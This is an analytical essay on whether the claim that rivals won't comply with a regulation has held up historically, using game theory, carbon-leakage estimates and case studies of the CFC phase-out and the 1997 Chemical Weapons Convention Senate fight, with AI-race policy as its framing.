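# How often has the claim that rivals won't comply been right about regulation?

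## The argument and how to test it

When a government proposes to ban or limit something, opponents often answer that rivals will carry on regardless, so the rule will achieve nothing or will hurt only those who obey it. This non-compliance claim has a long history in fights over chemicals, biotechnology, data protection, export controls and finance, and it is now a standard objection to AI safety rules. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a one-sided pause on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes this warning as an example of the argument.

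The claim has two parts, a prediction and an inference, which people usually state together. The prediction is that the named rivals will not adopt the rule, or will adopt it and then break it. The inference is that the rule is therefore useless, or harmful to those who keep it. Later events show, more or less, whether the prediction was right. Even if it was, the inference needs a separate argument about what the restraining party gains and gives up by restraint. For example, a city that bans coal fires gets cleaner air whether or not the next city does the same.

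The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a real example. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States had so much to lose from a thinner ozone layer that the required cuts were worth making "even if no other nation complied". If so, someone who predicted that every other signatory would cheat could have been right about that and still wrong to oppose the rule. Daniel Magraw, in a reply to the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, criticises cost-benefit analysis as unreliable, and the exact figures are open to dispute. But the argument requires only that the benefit at home exceed the cost at home.

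### Which rival, and which harm

Hostile states and competing economies are both rivals, but they behave quite differently. A hostile state may sign a treaty and cheat in secret, because it wants the forbidden thing and also wants others to give it up. A competing economy has less need for secrecy, because it can decline to adopt the rule and gain business as companies move to wherever the rules suit them. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, calls this movement regulatory arbitrage, and describes governments that use AI, privacy and intellectual property law to compete with one another.

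Competing firms are a different case because they often answer to the same government, so one law can bind them all. The claim applies to firms mainly when the restraint is voluntary or the competitor is abroad, and even then it isn't obvious that competitors will rush to fill the gap. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models several AI labs racing for a prize while sharing the danger. If one lab slows a little, its rivals slow as well when the prize, divided by what each lab has at stake, exceeds N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. Below that threshold, which is 3 for three labs and 15 for five, they speed up. The formula holds only for small changes from a position where all the labs behave alike, so it doesn't forecast what real companies would do. But it does mean that "they'll just go faster" is an assumption that needs defending.

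The type of harm matters at least as much as the type of rival. Pollution is an absolute harm, so each tonne cut means a tonne less of it, whatever anyone else emits. A military or commercial lead is valuable only relative to rivals, and a party that gives one up while its rival presses on may gain nothing. Roussel and colleagues include both absolute harm and relative advantage in a model of two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence. Losing control harms both states equally, while the winner's advantage is a separate quantity that ranges from zero to winner-takes-all. If the shared harm is large enough, each state does best to pause even while the other races. If the states are nearly level and think the shared harm is modest, both race.

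Many rules involve both harms at once. In the two-country simulation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the chance of a global AI catastrophe is 80% when both countries race at full speed, 29% when only the leader pauses for twelve months, and 27% when both do. These figures depend on the assumption that the first country to get through the dangerous period ends it for everyone. Under that assumption, the leader can get nearly all of the safety gain from a twelve-month joint pause by pausing alone. But if it pauses alone for longer than twelve months, the follower overtakes it.

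### A worked example of leakage

Suppose the world emits 100 units of a pollutant a year, 30 of them from one country, and that country adopts a rule that ends its emissions. Some of its factories reopen abroad, foreign producers expand to serve its old customers, and 40% of the cut reappears in countries without the rule.

| | Units |
| --- | --- |
| World total before the rule | 100 |
| Cut at home | −30 |
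| Reappears abroad (40% of 30) | +12 |
| World total after the rule | 82 |
| Net gain | 18 |

Nobody else adopted the rule and some countries profited from it, so the prediction came true in full. The net gain is still 18 units.

The 40% is leakage, the share of a restricted activity that moves to places without the rule. For carbon dioxide, the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines it as the rise in emissions outside the countries taking action, divided by the fall inside them. Leakage happens mainly when production moves, or when the countries taking action burn less fuel, which lowers the world price and leads others to burn more.

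Everyone else was already emitting their 70 units before the rule and would emit them without it, although opponents of a rule like to point to them. Countries that go on emitting while they enjoy the cleaner air are free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the conditions under which the temptation arises: each party's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, it loses more by contributing than it gains, and its choice has little effect on theirs. Free-riding is a grievance, and the prospect of it may stop anyone from acting at all, but only leakage undoes a cut that somebody has already made.

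Leakage would have to reach 100% to make the example rule useless, and exceed 100% to make pollution worse. Some models produce such rates. The IPCC cites one study with a range of 25% to 130% depending on the assumptions, but considers the top of the range unlikely, partly because the industries that can readily move abroad produce only 15–20% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) identifies provinces where a ban on Bitcoin mining, the electricity-intensive computing behind the currency, would raise world emissions. One would expect this where the computers are moved from a clean electricity grid to a dirty one.

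Estimates from actual trade are much lower. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD working paper on manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020, estimates a median leakage rate of about 3% and an average of 14%, with higher rates for small open economies and for basic metals. An earlier OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, estimates an offset of around 13% for cement and steel. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found a mean of 27% across simulations of emissions trading schemes, with a range from −8% to 90%. (A negative rate means emissions abroad also fall, for instance because cleaner technology spreads.) Even at 90%, the country in the example would have removed a net 3 units.

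These numbers probably make the rules look somewhat better than they should. The two OECD estimates cover leakage through trade but not through fuel prices. As the IPCC noted, most governments have also adjusted their climate policies to protect the industries most likely to leave, so leakage is low partly because legislators acted on the objection.

A gain of 18 units for the world does not necessarily mean a profit for the country. The country pays to eliminate 30 units but achieves a net reduction of only 18, so each unit of that reduction costs it two-thirds more than it would without leakage, and much of the benefit may go to foreigners. The regulation is therefore not useless, but it could still harm those who comply with it.

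### When restraint pays

For that, game theory is some help. Let two parties each choose whether to restrain themselves, and write down how good each outcome is for one of them, here called "you". Higher is better. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known such game, the payoffs run like this:

| Your payoff | Rival restrains | Rival does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You restrain | 3 | 0 |
| You do not | 5 | 1 |

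If the rival restrains itself, you get 5 by carrying on and 3 by restraining yourself too. If it doesn't, you get 1 by carrying on and 0 by restraining yourself alone. You therefore do better by carrying on, whatever the rival does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the rival reasons in the same way, so both end up with 1 when both could have had 3. The selfish move is usually called defection, which for a regulation means refusing a shared rule or breaking it after accepting it.

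A banned item, such as a chemical with a cheap substitute or a weapon that the army would rather not handle, may be worth little to its owner.

| Your payoff | Rival restrains | Rival does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You restrain | 4 | 2 |
| You do not | 3 | 1 |

Restraint is now the better choice whatever the rival does, by 4 to 3 if the rival also shows restraint and by 2 to 1 if it defects. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, calls this game Concord, or No Conflict, and shows that the prisoner's dilemma turns into it after only two changes, swapping the ranks of the two best outcomes and then those of the two worst. A penalty for defection or a better substitute might bring about these changes.

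In the second table, keeping the rule gets you 4 if the rival restrains itself and only 2 if it doesn't. Opponents of the rule are right that this is a real loss, but dropping the rule would reduce the 2 to a 1. The decision should rest on comparing your own options while holding the rival's conduct fixed, which means reading down a column. People who argue that rivals won't comply tend to read along a row, comparing what you get when the rival complies with what you get when it doesn't.

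In both tables, the best choice is the same whatever the rival does. It is to refuse restraint in the prisoner's dilemma and to accept it in Concord. For the claim to work as people phrase it ("*because* they won't comply, we shouldn't"), the best choice has to change with the rival's behaviour. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) describes such a game, the Stag Hunt, in which each hunter does best by helping to catch the stag if the others help, and by chasing a rabbit if they don't. A prediction that the others will defect is then a strong reason to defect. The paper also describes Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. In that game, a prediction that the rival won't swerve is a reason to swerve, so it counts in favour of restraint.

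Some rules are a bad deal whatever rivals do. According to the analyses that Sunstein found most influential, the United States would have lost on balance from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, even if every party had complied. Oye calls a situation Deadlock when at least one side prefers no agreement to one that is kept, which makes objections about cheating irrelevant.

The payoffs in a real dispute aren't given, so it is easy to pick the payoff table that suits one's conclusion. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars use them to explain. For any particular rule, the useful evidence is whether the owners of the banned thing were still paying for it, what the substitutes cost, and how much a lead over rivals was worth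 to whoever held it.

Where the payoffs do resemble the prisoner's dilemma, the claim is a reason not to act alone, but not a reason to reject a rule that binds both sides, because each side gets 3 if both comply and 1 if neither does. Such a rule needs verification, a way for parties to check whether others are complying. Oye notes that a party can reward cooperation and punish defection only if it can tell them apart. Slow detection does more damage when the parties are competing for a lead over each other. If a polluter cheats for a year, the others suffer a year of extra pollution and can then respond. By contrast, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms developing a dangerous technology. If one secretly runs at full speed while its rival keeps to a fraction g of that speed, the cheat gains a lead of L(1 − g), where L is the time before the rival finds out. At half speed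 and with a year's delay, the lead is six months' worth of progress, and the cheat keeps it even after being discovered.

### The scoring rule

To count as a test, the claim must have been recorded before the rule passed or while it was still being disputed. Otherwise it is too easy to find someone who seems to have predicted the outcome. The claim must also identify the rivals, at least roughly, because almost every rule has some violators.

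The prediction gets one of four marks:

- **Right**: most of the named rivals stayed out, or broke the rule on a scale that mattered to its purpose.
- **Partly right**: some of them did, or they did for a time, or the evasion was real but limited.
- **Wrong**: they adopted the rule and largely kept it, or behaved much as if they had.
- **Unsettled**: the evidence is missing or seriously disputed.

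Each prediction gets one score for ten years after the rule took effect and another for today, because rivals sometimes start complying late and sometimes start cheating late. Predictions about rules less than ten years old get only the second score. If the rule itself led rivals to comply, for example by threatening their exports, that counts against the prediction, because it was about how they would act once the rule existed.

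The inference gets a separate mark on the same scale. It is "right" if the party that restrained itself would have done better without the rule. This means comparing what happened with what would likely have happened had the rule never passed. The *leakage effect* entry from IPBES, the UN-backed biodiversity panel, similarly defines leakage using a cut measured "relative to a baseline". Comparing with the year before the rule would mislead, because emissions can rise after a ban and still be far lower than they would have been, and a factory that left after a new law may have been leaving anyway. Forecasts from the time, earlier trends and the experience of places without the rule help to estimate the baseline, but the estimate is still partly guesswork, so "unsettled" will be a more common mark for the inference than for the prediction. Well-documented fights are also not a random sample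 of all fights, which limits what any tally of the marks can prove.

A rule that failed for reasons unrelated to rivals does not count in the claim's favor. The test applies to the rule as legislators passed it, including any exemptions, even those they added because of the claim.

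## Ozone-destroying chemicals: from the 1978 US aerosol ban to illegal production in China

The first case is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stable, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. CFCs don't break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this theory in 1974.

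CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so it makes no difference where they come from. In *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* (1981), Rabin put the American share of world emissions at about a third, with emissions elsewhere growing by 9% a year. Rabin also reported a calculation by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that if the United States cut its emissions by 70% at once and no other country acted, the eventual loss of ozone would be 26% instead of 32%. Opponents of acting alone were therefore right about the physics, since one country could slow the damage but couldn't stop it.

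### The 1978 ban and who followed it

In 1974 American companies made 376 million kilograms of the two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, and 56% of that went into spray cans, according to EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988). Many consumers stopped buying the sprays after hearing the theory that CFCs destroy ozone. The household-products maker Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFC propellants, and other companies did the same. Consumers and companies had therefore already made much of the reduction when the federal government banned nearly all CFC sprays in 1978. By the mid-1980s sprays used only about 5% of American CFC production.

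Canada, Sweden, Norway and Belgium also banned CFC sprays, and Australia cut its use of them by 66%. The most important rival was the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, because European producers accounted for roughly another third of world emissions. The EEC settled for a 30% cut in aerosol use from 1976 levels and a promise not to add production capacity.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, cite an estimate that DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, and other American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market because of the solo ban. This estimate doesn't by itself support the producers' case, because a smaller market share doesn't mean that foreign companies took their customers. CFCs cost a lot to ship relative to their price, so factories mostly served nearby buyers, and the American share was bound to fall once Americans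 stopped buying CFC sprays.

The production figures that EPA collected allow a rough check on leakage. Between 1974 and 1985, American output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell by about 160 million kilograms, while output in the rest of the non-communist developed world rose by about 50 million. Even if all of that rise had been production that moved from the United States, leakage would have been a little over 30%. The true figure is probably much lower, because demand for refrigeration and foam was growing everywhere. However, foreign cuts in aerosol use may have hidden some displacement.

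Growth in those other uses did far more than leakage to cancel the gains from the ban. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989) shows that the main reporting companies' output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell from 812,522 tonnes in 1974 to less than 600,000 in 1982, then rose back to 806,476 tonnes by 1987. Americans contributed to the rebound. In the mid-1980s they still used 0.91 kilograms of the two chemicals per person per year, compared with 0.81 in the EEC and 0.48 in Japan, so it is a bit odd to describe the United States as the only country that had restrained itself.

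### What the producers said about acting alone

In 1980 the EPA proposed to go beyond sprays and freeze total CFC production. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of CFC producers and the industries that used CFCs, to oppose the freeze. The Alliance wanted any rule to apply worldwide. In 1986 its Richard Barnett wrote an article in EPA Journal titled "Ozone Protection: The Need for a Global Solution".

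According to a 1987 article, CFC suppliers and users had urged the US not to repeat its 1978 ban, "insisting unilateral action had hurt US industries and killed US jobs" and had done little to reduce world emissions. A lawyer read the article out in court years later, as recorded in McSpotlight's *Day 011* (1994).

Officials took the worry seriously. Rabin, who had worked at the EPA, asked whether foreign producers would "simply step into the breach" if the United States restricted its exports, but noted that high transport costs kept trade in CFCs small. The EPA rejected deep cuts in 1980. Rabin thought such cuts might have backfired by persuading foreign producers that the Americans had solved the problem. The agency also rejected waiting, because that would encourage other countries to do nothing. It proposed an immediate freeze, followed by deeper cuts once other producing countries took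 matching steps.

The EPA never finished that rule, but the non-compliance claim was at most a small part of the reason. By 1983 the National Academy of Sciences had lowered its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new environmental rules.

### Would acting alone have paid?

In 1988, after the Montreal Protocol was signed, the EPA estimated what would have happened if the United States had kept to the treaty's limits and no other country had joined. The dollar figures below are US benefits and costs up to 2075, in billions of 1985 dollars.

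| | Ozone loss by 2075 | Benefits | Costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No controls | 50% or more | – | – |
| United States alone | 27.4% | 1,373 | 21 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9% | 3,575 | 21 |

Acting alone, the United States would mostly have delayed ozone loss. By 2100 the loss in the American-only case reaches 49%, close to the 50% at which EPA capped its model. But the delay would have spared a great many Americans from skin cancer, and the estimated benefits are 65 times the costs. The calculation assumes full growth in CFC use abroad but no leakage. Leakage would have had to eliminate more than 98% of the benefits before the costs exceeded them.

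The EPA's inputs are debatable, since it valued each life saved at $3 million and discounted the future at only 2% a year. At 6%, the treaty's benefits from avoided cancer deaths were still about 12 times its costs, though the ratio for acting alone would presumably have been lower. Even so, this seems to be a clear example of payoffs that make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. The Americans still cared what their rivals did because a treaty would bring more than twice the benefit for the same money.

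### Why DuPont changed its position

In September 1986 the Alliance came out in favour of international limits on CFCs, and DuPont followed within days. DuPont (1986) publicly maintained that there was "no immediate danger" at current emission levels, but accepted that if emissions kept growing, to three to five times those levels, they would significantly damage the ozone layer.

DuPont attributed the change to science, with some justification. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that no model had predicted. DuPont's staff could see that growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than offset the decline in sprays. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began reviewing the evidence and found that continued growth would reduce ozone significantly in almost every scenario they tested.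 Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives most of the credit to an international network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who supplied information to governments and manufacturers and changed the positions of both the United States and DuPont.

Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on money. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had become poor products to sell, because the collapse of the spray market had left American factories with too much capacity and real prices had been flat for more than a decade. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s but stopped funding the research, since nobody would pay extra for them while CFCs were on sale. The company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and only a few large chemical companies had the skill to make them. Governments would have to restrict CFCs to create a market for the substitutes.

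DuPont's managers also faced the threat of regulation at home. An environmental group had sued the EPA over its unfinished 1980 rule, and the settlement committed the agency to a decision in 1987. Steed and the director of the Alliance believed strict American regulation was coming unless the industry acted. If DuPont was going to face limits anyway, it was much better off with ones that also applied to ICI in Britain and Atochem in France. Its support for the treaty depended on assurances from American officials that European producers would gain no advantage from the terms.

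The commercial explanation can't be complete, because margins were already thin in 1980, when DuPont was fighting the EPA. The scientific explanation can't be complete either. As governments agreed on the treaty in September 1987, a DuPont spokeswoman was still telling reporters that cutbacks were unnecessary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. The company announced a complete phase-out only in March 1988, nine days after an expert panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%. Most likely, the science made regulation probable, which made the substitutes worth selling. In the process, the prospect of foreign competitors continuing production, once used to argue against a rule, became a reason to extend the rule to them.

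### How the treaty changed rivals' incentives

*Stratospheric Ozone* (Nangle, 1989) reports that American negotiators had proposed eventual CFC reductions of up to 95% before the Montreal agreement. Their main rivals opposed long-term measures, including European countries, Japan and the Soviet Union. The compromise was to freeze CFC use at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. Twenty-four countries and the EEC signed the agreement on 16 September 1987.

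Days earlier, the American government had tried to keep the treaty from taking effect until every producing country approved it, to protect its own industry from any that stayed out. This would have given each of those countries a veto, and an editorial in the Los Angeles Times (1987) attacked it as bad trade policy. The negotiators instead let the treaty take effect once 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and dealt with the holdouts in other ways.

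One was a ban on trade. A year after the treaty took effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. The treaty also provided for extending the ban to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and for studying whether to cover goods made with CFCs but not containing them. It discouraged members from financing CFC factories in non-member countries or supplying the technology for them. A country that stayed out, hoping to take over the business members were giving up, would therefore have found its best export markets closed.

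Developing countries had a fair objection to the controls, since industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of the world's CFCs. The treaty let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person delay each step by ten years. This was a real concession, because it allowed CFC use to grow where demand was likely to rise fastest. It still wasn't enough for China or India, neither of which signed in 1987.

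Money helped change that. At a meeting in London in 1990, the members agreed to end CFC production altogether by 2000 and set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs of switching. The fund started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories.

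It is hard to say how much each device contributed, partly because giving up CFCs was easier than the industry had expected. A rival gains less by refusing to join when the alternatives are cheaper. Maxwell and Briscoe describe how DuPont had planned to sell a substitute to electronics companies, but many of them switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning.

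In 1988, EPA assumed that countries accounting for 94% of CFC use in the developed world outside the United States would take part in the Montreal Protocol, but only 65% in the developing world. The treaty now has 198 members, including every UN member state. In 2023, the UN Environment Programme reported that members had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls.

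Compliance was uneven despite those numbers. Russia missed its 1996 deadline and kept making CFCs until 2000, when foreign donors paid to close the factories. Smugglers also brought CFCs into the United States and Europe in the 1990s. The most serious breach came after the last legal deadline.

### The CFC-11 breach

Developing countries had to stop making CFCs by 2010, and governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. Old insulating foam leaks the gas for decades, so some emissions would continue, but they should have kept falling.

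Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used air measurements from remote sites around the world to estimate that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or about 25%. The concentration of CFC-11 fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also widened, which pointed to a new source in the north. Changes in the circulation of the stratosphere could account for part of these shifts, so the true rise in emissions may have been as little as half the estimate.

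*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) combined frequent readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with models of the wind to estimate where the CFC-11 had come from. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

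China accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the source of the rest, because large parts of the world have no monitoring station close enough to detect it. It may also have come from China, or from elsewhere.

Leaks from old foam could not easily explain such a large, sudden increase, so new production was the likely cause. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted to using CFC-11 to make foam, which they preferred because it was cheap and worked well.

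The Chinese government disputed the scale of the illegal production. Its inspectors checked more than a thousand companies in 2018 and found CFC-11 at only about ten, and officials argued that the illegal production they had uncovered was far too small to account for the measured emissions. The government still closed illegal factories and tightened monitoring. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province convicted a company that had bought about 850 tonnes of CFC-11 for foam-making. That is a small fraction of the amount estimated from atmospheric data, so either most producers escaped or the estimates are too high. Emissions later fell, which makes it more plausible that most producers escaped.

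Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (give or take 6,000) between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the breach, according to a follow-up study by Montzka and colleagues (2021). Park and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that annual emissions there had fallen by 10,000 tonnes (give or take 3,000) since 2014–2017.

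Much of the illegal CFC-11 is still in foam and will leak out over the coming decades. Montzka and colleagues estimate the extra stock at between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes, a wide range because the amount produced is so uncertain. Even the upper estimate is less than the world's combined production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1987.

Scientists discovered the breach by measuring the air, about five years after it began. The treaty's reporting system, which relied on governments to declare production, missed it because the illegal producers declared nothing to their government. For a pollutant, finding out five years late was good enough, because the violators gained no lasting lead.

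*Global increase of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons from 2010 to 2020* (Western et al., 2023) found rising emissions of five less common CFCs. Three can escape during the manufacture of other chemicals, which the treaty allows. The other two have no known use, and nobody has explained where they come from.

### Scoring the claim

Producers predicted that if the United States restricted CFCs, foreign competitors would carry on as before. The 1978 ban is the only real test of this prediction, and an imperfect one, because the clearest record of producers making it dates from the later fight over further limits. Ten years after the ban, a few countries had copied it and the EEC had made a much smaller cut, so the prediction was partly right. It is wrong today because those competitors have all given up CFC sprays. For the Montreal Protocol, the claim that rivals won't comply was wrong after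 ten years and is still wrong. Illegal production in China did breach the treaty, but it was small compared with the production the treaty ended, and it stopped soon after scientists exposed it.

The inference was very wrong for the treaty. It was probably wrong for the aerosol ban too, though less was at stake because consumers had already turned away from aerosol sprays and the ban can't have changed much. DuPont did lose sales, but most of them had been to Americans who no longer wanted the product, and repealing the ban would not have brought those sales back.

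## The chemical weapons ban: the 1997 Senate fight and what the "rogue states" did

Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans poison gas, had more reason to worry about cheats than the CFC producers did, because a government that hides nerve gas wants to be able to kill people with it, while the Chinese companies that broke the ozone treaty wanted cheap foam. The day before the vote in the US Senate, opponents there also named the states they distrusted, which makes this an unusually clear test of the claim that rivals won't comply.

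The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war but let countries make and store it. Iraq broke the Protocol in the 1980s by gassing Iranian troops, then gassed its own Kurdish villagers, which the Protocol didn't cover. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans making, storing and using chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. It also set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to carry out inspections, which the 1972 treaty on biological weapons doesn't provide for.

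By April 1997, 74 countries had ratified the Convention, so it was going to take effect on the 29th whether or not the United States ratified it. U.S. ratification required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Clinton administration had withdrawn the treaty the previous September because it didn't have the votes.

### The opponents' case

Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, opened the debate on 23 April. He said the treaty would affect almost none of the hostile governments whose gas threatened Americans, "such as Libya, Iraq, Syria, and North Korea" (Congressional Record, 1997). He also said Russia was already cheating by lying about its stockpile and developing a new generation of agents designed to get round the treaty.

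Jon Kyl of Arizona said that nine of the 14 countries suspected of having chemical weapons had not even signed the treaty, and listed Libya, Iraq, Syria, North Korea, Egypt, Sudan, Serbia, South Korea and Taiwan. He expected Iran, which had signed, to take the trade benefits and hide its weapons. He said that "those that intend to cheat will either cheat or not join at all". According to the Congressional Record, Kyl also read from a 1993 American intelligence estimate, which described the ability to monitor compliance as "severely limited". A determined country could use the delays the treaty allowed to protect a small secret programme. Even if inspectors caught it, Russia or China could veto any serious punishment in the UN Security Council.

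Opponents argued that the treaty was worse than nothing. They couldn't argue that it would disarm America while its enemies kept their chemical weapons, because the United States was already destroying its own. Moore (1997), in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, warned that the treaty would lull the Pentagon into neglecting gas masks and protective suits. Moore also warned that rogue states might join to learn how to hide their programmes, as Iraq had done with the nuclear treaty, and that two articles of the Convention, on sharing defensive equipment and on peaceful trade in chemicals, might help them to arm.

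Moore also objected that foreign inspectors would search American businesses and take their trade secrets. This partly conflicts with his complaint that inspections would be too weak to find a hidden weapons programme, since inspectors who missed a weapons programme would presumably also miss some of the trade secrets at a company like DuPont.

### A stockpile the army didn't want

In 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. Jack Reed, a Democratic senator and former army officer, told the Senate that the Pentagon had considered about 90% of it obsolete. The Congressional Record also quotes General John Shalikashvili, the country's most senior military officer, as saying "We do not need chemical weapons to provide an effective deterrent". Kyl and Moore both accepted that the destruction would go ahead without the treaty. This was Concord in the earlier payoff tables,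 and giving up chemical weapons was the better choice whatever Libya did.

The 1985 law renounced less than the senators suggested. Congress was clearing out old weapons to make way for "binary" ones, whose two ingredients mix in flight, and American production resumed in 1987. The United States fully renounced chemical weapons in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush promised to destroy the whole stockpile and, once the treaty took effect, never to use such weapons against anyone. The treaty therefore did require the United States to give up the right to retaliate with gas after a gas attack.

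Supporters did not promise that rogue states would comply. Reed thought it "safe to say that some who sign the treaty will cheat". William Cohen, the defence secretary, accepted that inspectors would struggle to detect small-scale production but thought they would have a better chance of detecting large programmes. Joe Biden, the senior Democrat on Helms's committee, pointed out that a Libyan gas stockpile was legal at the time. He argued that if the treaty made such stockpiles illegitimate, other countries would be more likely to support an American attack on one, even if Libya never joined.

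By then the two sides had agreed on 28 conditions for ratification, but Helms's version contained five more. Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, described them in an article reprinted in the Congressional Record. One would have made the United States wait to join until Russia had joined, and another until rogue states such as Iraq had. These two conditions would have written the claim that rivals won't comply into the terms of ratification. The Senate struck out all five and approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. North Korea has still not joined, so the United States would be outside the treaty today if the condition about rogue states had survived and had covered North Korea.

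### How the treaty checks on its members

A new member has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors then visit the sites, count the weapons and watch them being destroyed. This works well for weapons a government has declared.

Civilian industry is harder to check, because many ingredients have ordinary uses. Reed's example was a solvent for pen ink that can be turned into mustard gas. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents, such as sarin, and their closest ingredients. A member may hold no more than a tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses in bulk. Companies report production above certain amounts, and inspectors routinely visit a selection of plants.

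The lists also determine trade with countries outside the treaty. Members may not sell those countries Schedule 1 chemicals and, since 2000, may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them. Sales of Schedule 3 chemicals require a written assurance about their use. The Montreal Protocol similarly banned imports of CFCs from countries outside it. American negotiators had pushed for the chemical trade limits expecting other countries to be left outside, but by 1997 the limits threatened American exporters if the Senate rejected the treaty.

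The treaty provides challenge inspections to look for weapons that a government has not declared. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. But once the inspectors reach the country, the host can take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, and may cover equipment or limit access to protect secrets.

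In the treaty's first 28 years no member asked for such an inspection. The accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and the accused would be publicly cleared if the inspectors found nothing. Four and a half days is also long enough to move a few drums, as the 1993 intelligence estimate had foreseen. Governments have preferred to ask questions privately, or to have the OPCW set up special missions with the consent of the country concerned.

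The Senate weakened the inspection system a little. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) reprints President Clinton's certification that no sample taken in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory, and that inspectors would need a search warrant if a site's owner refused them entry. It would be awkward for the United States to object if Iran also refused to send its samples abroad.

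### What the named states did

The table covers the six states that mattered most in the debate. Of these, only Russia and Iran had signed by 1997, both on the first day, 13 January 1993.

| State | Joined | Declared | Breaches, proven or alleged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran | 3 November 1997 | Former production sites, no stockpile | US alleges an incomplete declaration and work on incapacitating drugs |
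| Russia | 5 November 1997 | About 40,000 tonnes, destroyed by 2017 | Nerve-agent poisonings in 2018 and 2020, which Russia denies |
| Libya | 6 January 2004 | About 25 tonnes of mustard agent, destroyed by 2014 | Hid some mustard-filled shells until 2011 |
| Iraq | 13 January 2009 | Remnants in two bunkers, dealt with by 2018 | None known |
| Syria | 14 September 2013 | About 1,300 tonnes, destroyed by 2016 | Hid weapons; used sarin and chlorine |
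| North Korea | Never | Nothing | Not bound by the treaty |

Russia and Iran ratified within seven months of the Senate vote. Berger had warned that waiting for Russia would give cover to Russian hardliners who wanted to keep their weapons. The timing is consistent with his warning, but it doesn't prove that the American vote led to the ratifications.

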